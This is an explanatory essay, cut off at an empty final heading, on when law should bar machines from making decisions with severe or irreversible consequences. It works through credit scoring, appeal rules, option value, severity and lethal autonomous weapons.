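# Automating decisions with irreversible and severe consequences: when AI should be barred from making them

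## What a bar on automated decisions is

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people that other people used to make, such as who gets a loan or insurance and which prisoners seem safe to release. Some of these systems apply a few fixed rules, while others run statistical models built from records of past cases. A bar on automated decisions is a rule that forbids machines from making a given kind of decision. The rule may or may not allow them to advise the person who decides.

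Bars on automated decisions are older than most of the technology they now govern. France's data protection act of 1978 prohibited automated court decisions, and European lawmakers later used the French rule as their model. The European Commission explained in 1992 that data processing may help someone decide, but "human judgment must have its place". *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) describes this history and notes that the European provision was nicknamed the Kafka provision.

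People most often justify bars on automated decisions by saying that some consequences are severe and irreversible. But lawmakers have also repeatedly written rules about refused loans, which are usually neither catastrophic nor final.

### A refused loan, step by step

A lender in Germany turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it negative information about her. Her complaint led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that describes how such an agency works. The agency assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. The prediction is expressed as a probability, called the score.

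Banks can build their own models in a similar way. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards and managers, describes how one is built and used. Developers run a learning algorithm on the transaction records of customers who did and did not repay their loans. The algorithm finds patterns associated with repayment and produces a model, which takes a new applicant's transactions and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank's system then uses these probabilities to approve or refuse loans in whatever way best serves the bank's aims, such as long-term profit.

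In a loan application, for example, the bank's system collects the applicant's statements (data) and computes an 81% chance of repayment (score). The bank requires at least 85%, so the system marks the file "refuse" (recommendation). At some point the refusal becomes settled (decision), and then a letter goes out and the file closes (execution).

Engineers have a similar breakdown. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each can be automated to a different degree, on a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic. In the middle of the scale, the machine makes a recommendation, or it decides and a person may approve or veto the decision. The bank's "refuse" mark therefore already partly automates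 the deciding step.

A machine can replace a person at each of these steps, but some raise more concern than others. Few people mind if software fetches the bank statements or prints the letter. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*. They found that automating the acquisition of information, its analysis and the final action tends to bring more benefit and less trouble than automating the decision. Automating the decision removes discretion, the room a rule leaves to the person who applies it to a particular case. A loan officer who hears that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital can take that into account. As Caetano and colleagues point out, a system that both generates the rules and executes them has no such room.

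### Who made the decision

A fully automated decision takes effect on a person without anyone having considered that person's case. In the loan system, managers chose the objective, developers built the software, and somebody set the cut-off at 85%, but they considered applicants in general. If nobody considered a particular applicant's case, a refusal is fully automated. Even a simple spreadsheet rule that rejects everyone under a certain income makes fully automated decisions.

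Decision support is a score, ranking or recommendation that a person uses when deciding. A requirement for a final human decision means that a person, not the system, must decide the outcome of each case.

These definitions leave some awkward cases. Suppose a system sends out its refusals at midnight unless an officer stops them, and the officer goes home without opening the list. The refusals are fully automated because nobody considered the cases, even though the officer had a veto. If the officer instead opens each file and clicks "confirm" after four seconds, the system is decision support on paper, but it is less clear whether the officer considered the cases.

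OQ's case centred on a problem of this kind, but with two companies instead of one. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But the German court that first heard the dispute had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. The CJEU concluded that where a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy in declining to tell OQ which factors went into her score and how they were weighted. The CJEU reasoned partly that if only the bank "decided", SCHUFA would owe her no fuller explanation, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally do not know how the score works.

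So having a person at the end of the process does not guarantee that a person made the decision. Where courts draw this line matters a good deal. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), much real-life automated decision-making supplements human judgement and appears to escape Europe's general prohibition.

### Four rules, from notice to ban

A legislator who worries about refusals like OQ's can choose from roughly four rules. From weakest to strongest, they are notice, human review on request, a final human decision in every case, and a ban on using the system even to support a human decision.

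Under a notice rule, the bank must tell applicants that a machine had a part in the outcome, but the same people are still refused. Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which governs consumer credit, imposes a duty of this sort for refusals. Notice does more good when it comes early. Caetano and colleagues recommend showing people the data and the provisional result before anything becomes final, which they call preemptive contestability. In their example, a motorist was fined because a camera system mistook the lettering on someone's T-shirt for the motorist's number plate. The photographs came with the fine, and a phone call got it cancelled before the motorist had paid. Similarly, a loan applicant who could see that the bank had counted a closed debt as open might get a refusal stopped.

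Under human review on request, a machine makes the first decision and a person reviews it if the applicant asks. The same directive gives borrowers the right to a clear explanation, to put their own point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the decision. French borrowers have had these rights since 20 November 2026, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026), which warns that the lender can still refuse again. Spain missed the same deadline for passing its own version, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). Britain has moved its general data law towards this pattern. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a machine there may now make most consumer credit decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided that the people affected get information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest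 the result.

If a person must make the final decision in every case, nobody has to ask for human review. A loan officer reads each application, looks at the score and decides, and the bank may not send out a refusal that came straight from the system. This is expensive because the officer spends time on hundreds of files in which nothing is in dispute. The bank also can no longer approve or refuse applications instantly online. A legislator could cut the cost by requiring a person only for refusals, since few applicants object to being approved.

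If the system is banned even as support, the loan officer doesn't see the score and works from payslips and bank statements, as officers once did. Such a ban makes sense only to someone who thinks the score does harm even when a human makes the decision, perhaps because officers will follow it whatever the file shows, or because it reflects something that should have no bearing on a loan. A narrower remedy for the second problem is to forbid the input. The European Union directive excludes data on matters such as health, ethnic origin and religious belief from creditworthiness assessments, and rules out social networks as a source. These limits apply equally to human assessors and machines.

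Only an outright ban and a requirement that a human make the final decision are bars in the strict sense. Notice and review requirements still let the machine decide, but they give the applicant some way to respond to the decision.

### Two kinds of mistake

Any system that sorts people will make mistakes in two directions. A false positive is a case in which the system reports the thing it is looking for and the thing isn't there. A false negative is a case in which the thing is there and the system misses it. The bank's system looks for people who will default, so a false positive is an applicant it refuses who would have repaid, and a false negative is an applicant it approves who then defaults. (If the bank described its system as looking for good customers, the labels would swap. It is worth checking which way round an author has them.)

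Take 1,000 invented applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. Suppose that each repaid loan earns the bank €500 and each default costs it €5,000. The bank can set its cut-off leniently or strictly:

| Cut-off | Refused | False positives | False negatives | Correct out of 1,000 | Bank's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | −€50,000 |
| Lenient | 70 | 30 | 60 | 910 | €135,000 |
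| Middle | 150 | 90 | 40 | 870 | €205,000 |
| Strict | 260 | 180 | 20 | 800 | €260,000 |

At the middle cut-off, the system is right about 87% of applicants and wrongly refuses only 10% of those who would have repaid. Yet 90 of the 150 people it refuses would have repaid, so 60% of its refusals are mistakes. This happens because good borrowers outnumber bad ones nine to one, so 10% of the good borrowers is more people than the 60 bad borrowers it correctly refuses. The same thing happens wherever a system searches for something rare, such as fraud or a dangerous disease.

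A single accuracy figure can also mislead about what a system is for. Approving everyone gets 90% of cases right but loses money. The most profitable cut-off in the table is the least accurate of the four, and it turns away 180 people who would have repaid their loans. Every row uses the same model with a different cut-off, which the bank chose. Moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for the other. A false positive harms the applicant who is wrongly refused, while a false negative mostly harms the bank, though it also harms a borrower who is given a loan she could never afford.

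The bank also finds out about bad loans much more easily than wrong refusals, because defaults show up in its accounts, while a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show whether they would have repaid. It could therefore use the strict cut-off for years with little evidence that most of its refusals were wrong.

Human review on request can reach only wrongful refusals (false positives), because nobody appeals against an approval, and it reaches only some of those. If a third of the 150 refused applicants ask for a review, and the wrongly refused are as likely to ask as the rest, 30 of the 90 wrongly refused get one. If a human must make the final decision in every case, a person reviews all 1,000 files, but may or may not do better than the system did.

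### The question, and an answer from 1979

If the system makes more mistakes than loan officers do, or worse ones, that is reason enough to keep it away from the decision. Caetano and colleagues argued partly in this way in 2022, when they called AI an immature technology and advised organisations to ask whether they should use it at all before asking how. Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to automate less where stakes are high also concerns performance, because a person who has stood idle may handle a failure badly. These arguments no longer apply if the machine becomes good enough. A lasting bar needs a different justification, so the question is which properties of a decision, if any, justify forbidding a machine to make it even when the machine performs well.

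In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) asks whether it is enough that a machine is better equipped to handle a situation safely. She was discussing the Asilomar AI Principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The psychologist Joshua Greene told her he found it hard to see what breaking that principle would look like, because people build the machines and so have in some sense delegated whatever the machines decide. He takes the principle to mean that people should delegate deliberately. That seems right, but it leaves open which decisions people should decline to delegate.

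High stakes are the usual criterion proposed for a bar, but they are hard to judge even for a loan. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who rates automated lending as fairly low in stakes because, at worst, borrowers default and the company has to go to court. Pearce contrasts this with a hospital waiting list, where putting patients in the wrong order could kill someone. His worst case for the loan, though, is the lender's loss. The drafters of Europe's data protection law considered the refused applicant, and listed the automatic refusal of online credit among their examples of decisions that significantly affect a person.

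The best-known short answer is a slide, apparently from IBM training material of 1979, which argues that because "a computer can never be held accountable", it "must never make a management decision". The slide does not mention stakes. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. The page was reportedly found among the work papers of the poster's father, and the poster later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed it. IBM's corporate archivist searched several times and could not find the presentation, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's article cites only an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" as the source of the words. The slide may well be genuine, but the evidence for it is a photograph and one person's account, and nothing shows that it was ever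 IBM policy.

The slide's argument has a gap. Its conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and a manager who hands lending decisions over to a machine can still answer for the results. If that reply fails, it will be because responsibility gets lost between the machine and the manager. Pearce thinks this often happens. In his experience, when accountability is spread across a whole organisation, no one tends to be held accountable. The slide's reasoning also applies as much to trivial management decisions as to grave ones, so it differs from the usual reasons for a bar, which are that a decision's consequences are severe and permanent.

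## Irreversible consequences

People who oppose automating a decision often say that the decision is irreversible. They may mean any of four things by this, and a consequence that is irreversible in one sense can be fairly easy to reverse in another.

In the plainest sense, a consequence is irreversible when it cannot be physically undone. If a surgeon removes the wrong kidney, no later decision will reverse the loss. Software can also cause such losses, for example by deleting the only copy of a file.

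A consequence can also be legally final. Suppose a benefit office wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant misses the deadline for appealing. The refusal then stands, even if everyone agrees it was a mistake. The office can't pay because of a legal rule rather than a physical obstacle, and a legislature could change that rule.

Other consequences could be undone, but only too late or by sacrificing too much. A school expels a pupil in her exam year, and eighteen months later a tribunal orders the school to take her back. By then she has missed the exams and her friends have left. Officials also grow attached to what they have already done, so a decision that is formally reversible can get harder to reverse over time. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) cites a 1989 judgment in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeal court judge, pointed out that people are reluctant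 to tear down a project once they have built it.

Finally, money can compensate people for some losses without restoring what they had. If a city demolishes a family's house by mistake and pays them the full market price, they can buy another house but can't get back the one they lost. Lawyers call this irreparable harm, and American judges have to look for it when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order issued before the case is decided. Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, counts only the harm that would remain even if the plaintiff won. For example, if a company sues to protect a trade secret and the other side discloses it before the trial, winning can't make it secret again.

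How irreversible a decision is depends partly on what people arrange beforehand. Bray notes that a defendant could post a bond large enough to cover any harm to the plaintiff, which might reduce the irreparable injury to zero. Similarly, a legislature can lengthen an appeal deadline, and a school can hold an expelled pupil's place open for a term. No such arrangement would help the surgeon's patient. But where one is possible, a legislator worried about irreversible mistakes by machines could make the decision easier to reverse instead of barring machines from making it.

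How long a harm lasts is separate from whether it can be reversed. A false debt might stay on someone's credit record for ten years, even though a clerk could delete it in a minute. A night in a police cell is over by morning but can't be undone. The US Supreme Court conflated the two properties in a 1987 case that Sunstein discusses, when it called environmental injury often "permanent or at least of long duration, i.e., irreparable". Canada's federal rules on automated decisions, by contrast, mention both reversibility and duration.

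### Every act is irreversible in some respect

In a sense, every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. Sunstein raises this difficulty himself. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back, and a couple who spend July in Greece can't spend that July anywhere else. If every act is irreversible, then irreversibility can't distinguish the decisions a machine may make from the ones it may not.

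Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. Any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, but people who worry about irreversible harm mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but too minor to need a special principle. Sunstein also suspects that no sharp line separates the reversible from the irreversible. The better question is usually how much it would take to undo the change.

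Calling a decision "irreversible" is partly a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how difficult or expensive undoing it must be before the word applies. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews how environmental scientists use the term and finds that it often expresses norms as well as facts. A law that bars machines from making "irreversible" decisions therefore leaves courts or officials to decide much of what the word covers.

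The reply to the objection excludes trivial losses, but then the concern depends largely on how grave a loss is, and irreversibility only amplifies it. Sunstein accepts this for the everyday meaning of "irreversible", but he thinks that two other ideas of irreversibility remain valid. One is uniqueness. People don't value a species, a friendship or a child on the same scale as money, and when they call such a loss irreversible, they partly mean that nothing could replace it. They still make trade-offs, as when parents take some precautions for their children and not others. Uniqueness fits the example of the demolished house, but Sunstein admits that it doesn't point to any particular rule. The other idea is that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open, and economists have turned this into a calculation.

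### Precaution and option value

The precautionary principle is a looser, political version of this idea. Under the wording governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak versions like this one sensible because a government can reasonably act before harm is proven. But the wording doesn't specify how much precaution is justified. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed a version that at least includes a price. In this version, regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should in effect pay for an option to prevent it later.

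Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. In the classic treatment, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) imagine an authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. Loggers can still cut down the forest next year if the authority preserves it this year, but once cut down, it is effectively gone. When nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is, comparing the average value of logging with the average value of preserving leaves out the benefit of waiting, which is that the authority will choose with better information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefit of an irreversible decision should be lowered to reflect the options it destroys. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year.

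Waiting to learn more before deciding has value only if there is uncertainty, there is a prospect of reducing it over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. People tend to forget the second condition. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, says that there is nothing to gain by delay if the ignorance can't be resolved.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their irreversible act is spending money that a firm can't recover (a sunk cost), such as on an advertising campaign. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to wait for news that might have changed its decision, and Dixit and Pindyck count this loss as part of the cost of investing. A project can therefore be profitable on average and still be worth postponing.

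The OECD chapter explains that the value of waiting arises even for someone who doesn't mind risk and simply takes the choice with the best average result. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) describes this result as established for all-or-nothing choices. Economists had argued that it often fails when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much to invest, but Narain and colleagues think the genuine exceptions are rather special. The dispute doesn't affect the example that follows, because an expulsion is all-or-nothing.

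### A pupil who is probably guilty

A school believes that one of its pupils has committed a serious offence. On the evidence so far, the pupil is 85% likely to be guilty, and the school will learn the truth in two weeks. On an invented scale, expelling a guilty pupil scores 10 and expelling an innocent one scores −40. Waiting subtracts 1, whatever the outcome, because the two weeks are unpleasant for everyone.

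| Choice | If guilty (85%) | If innocent (15%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expel now | 10 | −40 | 2.5 |
| Wait two weeks, then expel only if guilty | 9 | −1 | 7.5 |
| Expel now, if the school could undo a mistake | 10 | −2 | 8.2 |

Expelling the pupil now is worth 2.5 and doing nothing is worth zero, so a school that considered only those two options would expel him. But waiting is worth three times as much as expelling him now, because the school can still expel him if he is guilty but won't have expelled him if he is innocent.

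The third row changes only the harm from a wrongful expulsion. If the school could undo the expulsion, reducing that harm to 2, expelling now would be worth 8.2, which is more than waiting. The evidence would be just as weak and the school just as likely to be wrong, but a mistake would do too little harm to justify putting up with two bad weeks to avoid it.

The third row assumes that the truth still comes out after the pupil has gone. If the school drops its inquiry once he leaves, nobody learns that he was innocent, and the harm from the mistake is 40 after all. An appeal process makes a decision reversible only if somebody finds the mistakes. The bank has the same problem, because it never hears from the good customers it turned away.

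The gain from waiting has two parts, which Traeger (2013) separates in *What's the Option?* because economists had confused them. If the school waited and learned nothing, it would expel the pupil two weeks later on the same evidence, for an average of 1.5. Learning the truth raises this to 7.5, so the learning is worth 6, which is Arrow and Fisher's quantity. Dixit and Pindyck's quantity is the net gain from being able to postpone, 7.5 minus 2.5, or 5. In this example the two quantities differ by the loss caused by the delay.

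The school should therefore wait only if what it expects to learn is worth more than 1. An imperfect inquiry can pass this test. If it cleared half of all innocent pupils and never cleared a guilty one, waiting would be worth 4.5, and even an inquiry that cleared only one innocent pupil in six would break even. But if the school were already 98% sure, it should expel at once, even though the expulsion would be just as irreversible, because the expected harm of a mistake would be 0.8, less than the harm of waiting.

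Option value can be large or small in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but getting the ordinary valuations right mattered considerably more. The school might likewise gain more from checking whether 40 is the right figure for the harm of a wrongful expulsion than from refining how it values waiting.

### When waiting does the damage

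Refusing or postponing a decision can also be irreversible, so delay isn't always the cautious choice. Sunstein reports that some American appeal courts used to presume that a threat to the environment justified an injunction, except when the injunction would itself do irreparable harm. For example, if blocking a logging road kept crews from removing diseased trees, the infection might spread through the forest. In climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better science, but the warming that happens during the wait is practically irreversible too. Sunstein concludes that one has to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, and that for climate change the comparison favours acting.

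The school could face this too. Suppose the offence was a knife attack, and a guilty pupil who stays has a one in ten chance of seriously wounding someone during the two weeks, a harm of 100. This lowers the average value of waiting by 8.5, to −1. Expelling the pupil at once is still worth 2.5, so it is now the better choice.

But the school could also send him home for two weeks while it investigates. Say we subtract 2 for this instead of 1, because he misses lessons. Suspending him is then worth 6.5, far more than either expelling him now or keeping him in class. Suspension protects the other pupils, and the school can still take him back.

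Option value still matters even if the objection defeats the rule "when in doubt, wait", but the search shifts towards measures that keep both sides' options open. Preliminary injunctions are a well-developed example. In Bray's account, a judge should consider the irreparable harm from granting the order and from refusing it, and how much the court is likely to learn as the case goes on. The judge can grant an order for a day or a month and revise it later. Brooks (2023) similarly argues that the court should weigh the option value of each provisional choice, because these hearings are distinctive in that the court will get to reconsider. Irreversible gains may matter too. *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) points out that a mistaken order can leave one side permanently better off, and that courts have tended to ignore this.

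Sometimes no holding measure exists. A doctor with a patient who is bleeding to death can't operate provisionally. Where one does exist, it may burden people other than those it protects. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open can fall mostly on the people least able to bear it. A benefit office that held every claim for two weeks to avoid mistakes would leave honest claimants without rent money. Requiring a person to decide every case also harms people through delay whenever there are more cases than reviewers can handle.

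### From waiting to a human decision

Nothing in the table depends on who is deciding. Suppose a program would hold the file for two weeks, request the camera footage and expel the pupil only if the footage confirmed his guilt, whereas a head teacher would lose her temper and expel him on the first afternoon. If the argument from option value is right, the program would handle the case better. The argument supports delay and more evidence, but it needs a further premise to show that a human must decide.

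Citing Arrow and Fisher and Dixit and Pindyck, Li (2026) argues in *Metis AI* that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early, because they treat each decision as a one-off calculation and give too little weight to the options it closes off. This is a fair description of a badly designed system, but the error comes from failing to consider waiting, not from maximising expected value. A school that compares only "expel" with "don't expel" makes the same error without AI, and can correct it by adding "wait" to its choices. Traeger's sophisticated decision maker also maximises expected value, and gets the timing right. A system that can't represent waiting should not decide expulsions until that flaw is fixed.

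A better argument applies option value to the bar itself. A legislature that forbids automated expulsions this year can lift the ban next year, but a pupil whom a faulty system expels may never recover the lost schooling. The bar keeps options open while nobody knows how reliable the system is. This seems to be a good argument for a temporary bar. It weakens as evidence about the system's reliability comes in, and it assumes that such evidence will come in, which a total ban could prevent. A sensible legislature would let schools run the system on real cases, without acting on its output, to see how often it was right. The argument also fails if human decisions are irreversibly harming pupils in the meantime.

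The argument for a lasting bar needs another premise. One candidate is that people are better at noticing when evidence is missing and getting it. That may be true in comparison with a given AI system, but it could stop being true if AI performance improves.

Another reason to require a person is that people are slow, so the rule is a crude way to delay a decision. Sunstein observes that people sometimes want less flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and a school might likewise want to prevent itself from deciding in a hurry. But a compulsory two-week wait would do this more cheaply and reliably, and a program could easily follow it.

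Li's other arguments look more promising because they don't depend on irreversibility. Li thinks that when participants have the same facts but disagree about what they mean, only people can settle the disagreement. If so, option value helps little in those cases, since two more weeks of evidence won't settle it. Li also argues that some decisions, including some that are trivial for a computer, need a particular person to be responsible for the outcome. Li distinguishes these properties from irreversibility with the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade, which is irreversible but raises no question of values or relationships.

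Irreversibility might still strengthen the case for having a person responsible for the decision. When nobody can restore what the victim lost, an honest account from whoever did it may be most of what the victim can still get. Irreversibility also affects the right to challenge a decision. Winning an appeal after a kidney has been removed does little for the patient, so the challenge has to come before the operation. This means someone must hear the patient first, but it doesn't settle whether that someone has to be human.

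The remaining possible reason to bar AI from these decisions is that some losses are so grave that only a person should be allowed to impose them. Irreversibility would then matter mainly because it makes such losses worse.

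## Severe consequences and decisions to kill

If some losses are too severe for a machine to impose, legislators need a way to identify them. Severity has at least four parts: how badly each person is harmed, how many people are harmed, how vulnerable they are, and which right is affected.

Depth is how much worse off a decision leaves someone. A €60 fine is a shallow harm to most people, while losing a leg is a deep harm to anyone. The number of people affected also matters, since software that wrongly cuts off the water to a whole street does more harm than software that cuts off one house. Vulnerability matters because the same €60 can mean a week without heating for someone with no savings. Even if vulnerability is only a guide to depth, it is useful to list it separately, because the people who write a rule rarely know how much each person will suffer but often know that a system will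 mostly deal with children or patients.

If we judge a decision's severity by the right it affects, we also count harms that barely affect a person's life. Suppose an election office's software wrongly removes a man from the electoral roll. He wasn't planning to vote and never finds out. His life is no worse, but he has lost the ability to vote, which democracies treat as a basic right.

A legislator also has to choose which consequences count when grading a decision's severity. Someone refused a parking permit could miss a dialysis appointment and die, so if decisions were graded by their worst imaginable outcome, almost all of them would be severe. It seems more workable to count the consequences that the people running the system could reasonably foresee, including those that would affect only an unlucky minority.

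### Where severity and irreversibility overlap

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". Scale is roughly how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can return the victims to a position at least as good as before. Irreversibility is therefore part of severity. Yet under Principle 24, companies should first address the most severe harms "or" those that delay would make irremediable, as though these were separate groups.

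This overlap causes trouble in a rule about "severe and irreversible" harm. An official who grades a harm as severe because it is permanent has met both conditions with one finding. It is clearer to use "severe" only for how bad a harm is if it stands, and to leave the question of undoing it to "irreversible". Each can then occur without the other:

| | Someone can undo it in time | Nobody can undo it in time |
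|---|---|---|
| Severe | A benefit office stops a disabled man's only income, but can restore it with arrears before his rent is due | A transplant service sends the only matching liver to the wrong patient, and the right one dies |
| Not severe | A library's system suspends the wrong reader's card | A photo app deletes one of forty near-identical holiday pictures |

A bar on automating decisions with "severe and irreversible" consequences covers only decisions that meet both conditions, such as the one about the liver. If the drafters write "severe or irreversible", the bar also covers decisions that meet just one, including the one about the holiday picture, where the loss is irreversible but minor.

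Barring AI from decisions that are severe "or" irreversible, rather than severe "and" irreversible, could leave people with far more cases to decide. Suppose a city's software makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 50 are severe and irreversible, 450 are severe but reversible, 1,500 are irreversible but minor, and 8,000 are neither. With "and", a person must decide 50 cases. With "or", a person must decide 2,000, three quarters of them minor. If an official can properly consider eight cases a day, the 50 cases would take one official about six days, while the 2,000 would take a dozen officials all month.

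If the bar covers only decisions that are both irreversible and severe, a benefit office could escape it by creating an appeal, because its severe decisions would then look reversible. That is a good outcome if the appeal restores a claimant's income before the rent is due, but a loophole if it takes nine months. If the bar covers decisions that are either irreversible or severe, adding an appeal wouldn't exempt the office's severe decisions, but the office would have one less reason to build a decent appeal system.

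The Rio Declaration also uses "or", but that wording matters less in a general principle than in a rule that bars automation. A city that doesn't trust its appeals could simply bar automation of "severe" decisions, which would send 500 cases to a person without affecting the holiday pictures.

### Small harms repeated many times

All these wordings apply to one decision at a time, so they don't cover harms that are small in each case but large in total. Suppose an energy company's software overcharges two million customers by €4 a month, or €96 million a year in total. No customer suffers a severe harm, and the company could refund anyone who complained, but few people will spend an afternoon on the phone over €4.

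An audit would help, because the overcharges have a single cause and whoever finds it can correct them all at once. (A thousand clerks would make different mistakes, which are harder to track down but less likely to affect everyone.) Having a person decide every case would be a poor remedy, because someone would have to read two million bills a month. The number of people affected is therefore a strong reason to test and monitor a system, but a weaker reason to have a person make each decision.

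Small harms can also add up to a severe one when they fall on the same person. Suppose forty landlords use the same screening service, which has confused a tenant with someone with the same name who was evicted. Each refusal is minor because she could rent elsewhere, but after forty of them she has nowhere to live, even though no landlord made a severe decision. To protect her, a rule would have to cover the screening service, much as the EU's Court of Justice treated scoring by the German credit agency SCHUFA as a decision in its own right.

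### Killing by machine

Killing is as severe as a harm can be. It ends every other right a person has, and nobody can undo it or compensate the victim. It therefore qualifies whether a bar on AI decisions requires both severity and irreversibility or only one of them. If these two properties alone ever justify a lasting bar, they should justify one on AI decisions to kill.

The dispute is mostly about weapons. An autonomous weapon follows steps like those of the bank's loan system. Sensors collect data, software compares the data with a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank, and the weapon fires if the match is close enough. The definition that government experts agreed at the UN in September 2026 covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Under an earlier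 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), such a weapon still counted as autonomous if a person had set the target parameters, as a person set the bank's cut-off.

It may be hard to say where such a weapon begins and ends. In the EJIL:Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a networked force one sensor may spot a target, another component may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. The new definition depends on what the combination is capable of, so Sari thinks it could cover equipment that is not itself a weapon, merely because it might feed data to one.

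People who want to bar such weapons from killing on their own usually give three reasons: dignity, accountability and the laws of war.

The dignity argument is that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a profile. On this view, the victim suffers a wrong in addition to death, because no one considered whether this person should die. In JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), an expert from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president have jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

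An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that a gunner who shells a map reference doesn't consider the people there either. A defender can answer that the gunner at least chose that place and could have held fire, though this is a rather thin form of respect. A harder case is one where soldiers taking a village would wrongly kill five civilians and machines would wrongly kill three. Someone who still prefers the soldiers accepts two more deaths for the sake of a more dignified way of killing. The argument depends on whether dignity matters enough to justify those deaths. If it does, it would justify a bar even on very accurate machines, which the other arguments may not.

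The accountability argument starts from the fact that the laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN group, told ThePrint in March 2026 that some states think this leaves a gap that new rules should close. The 2025 draft included the principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Even so, there may be no person who can be held responsible. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander whose well-tested weapon unexpectedly hits a school bus may have had neither. Missiles fired by soldiers also go astray, so anyone making the argument has to show that autonomy makes the problem worse, for example because the commander didn't know what the weapon would aim at.

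The legal argument mainly concerns three duties. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where. A commander who lacks this information can hardly weigh the danger to civilians.

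Better machines would weaken this argument but might not remove it. Developers can test whether software recognises a tank because there is a correct answer, but they have no comparable test for whether destroying a bridge is worth the expected deaths of four civilians. Commanders disagree about such judgments even when they have the same facts, so it isn't clear what a machine's error rate would measure.

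### Whether machines would kill fewer people by mistake

The main argument on the other side is that machines might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended this view since the 2000s. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, and that it won't shoot out of fear or revenge. Russia made a related claim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the Russian delegate said that these weapons have big advantages, including reducing the kind of harm the laws of war are meant to limit, and that there is no convincing case for extra restrictions.

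The ICRC replies that promoters of new weapons often promise more precision and humanity, but that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This is a good reason to distrust the promise, but the ICRC isn't comparing autonomous weapons with human-aimed ones, and a war can be devastating because of whom commanders choose to attack or how often. Russia's delegate, whose country builds such weapons, offered no figures either.

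A lower error rate wouldn't guarantee fewer deaths. If soldiers carry out 100 strikes and 10% hit the wrong people, there are ten wrongful strikes. If a machine errs only 5% of the time but makes attacking so easy that the army carries out 1,000 strikes, there are fifty. Arkin compares individual decisions, but the total harm also depends on how many are made. Limiting the number of attacks might therefore save more lives than having a person approve each one.

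### What states have agreed

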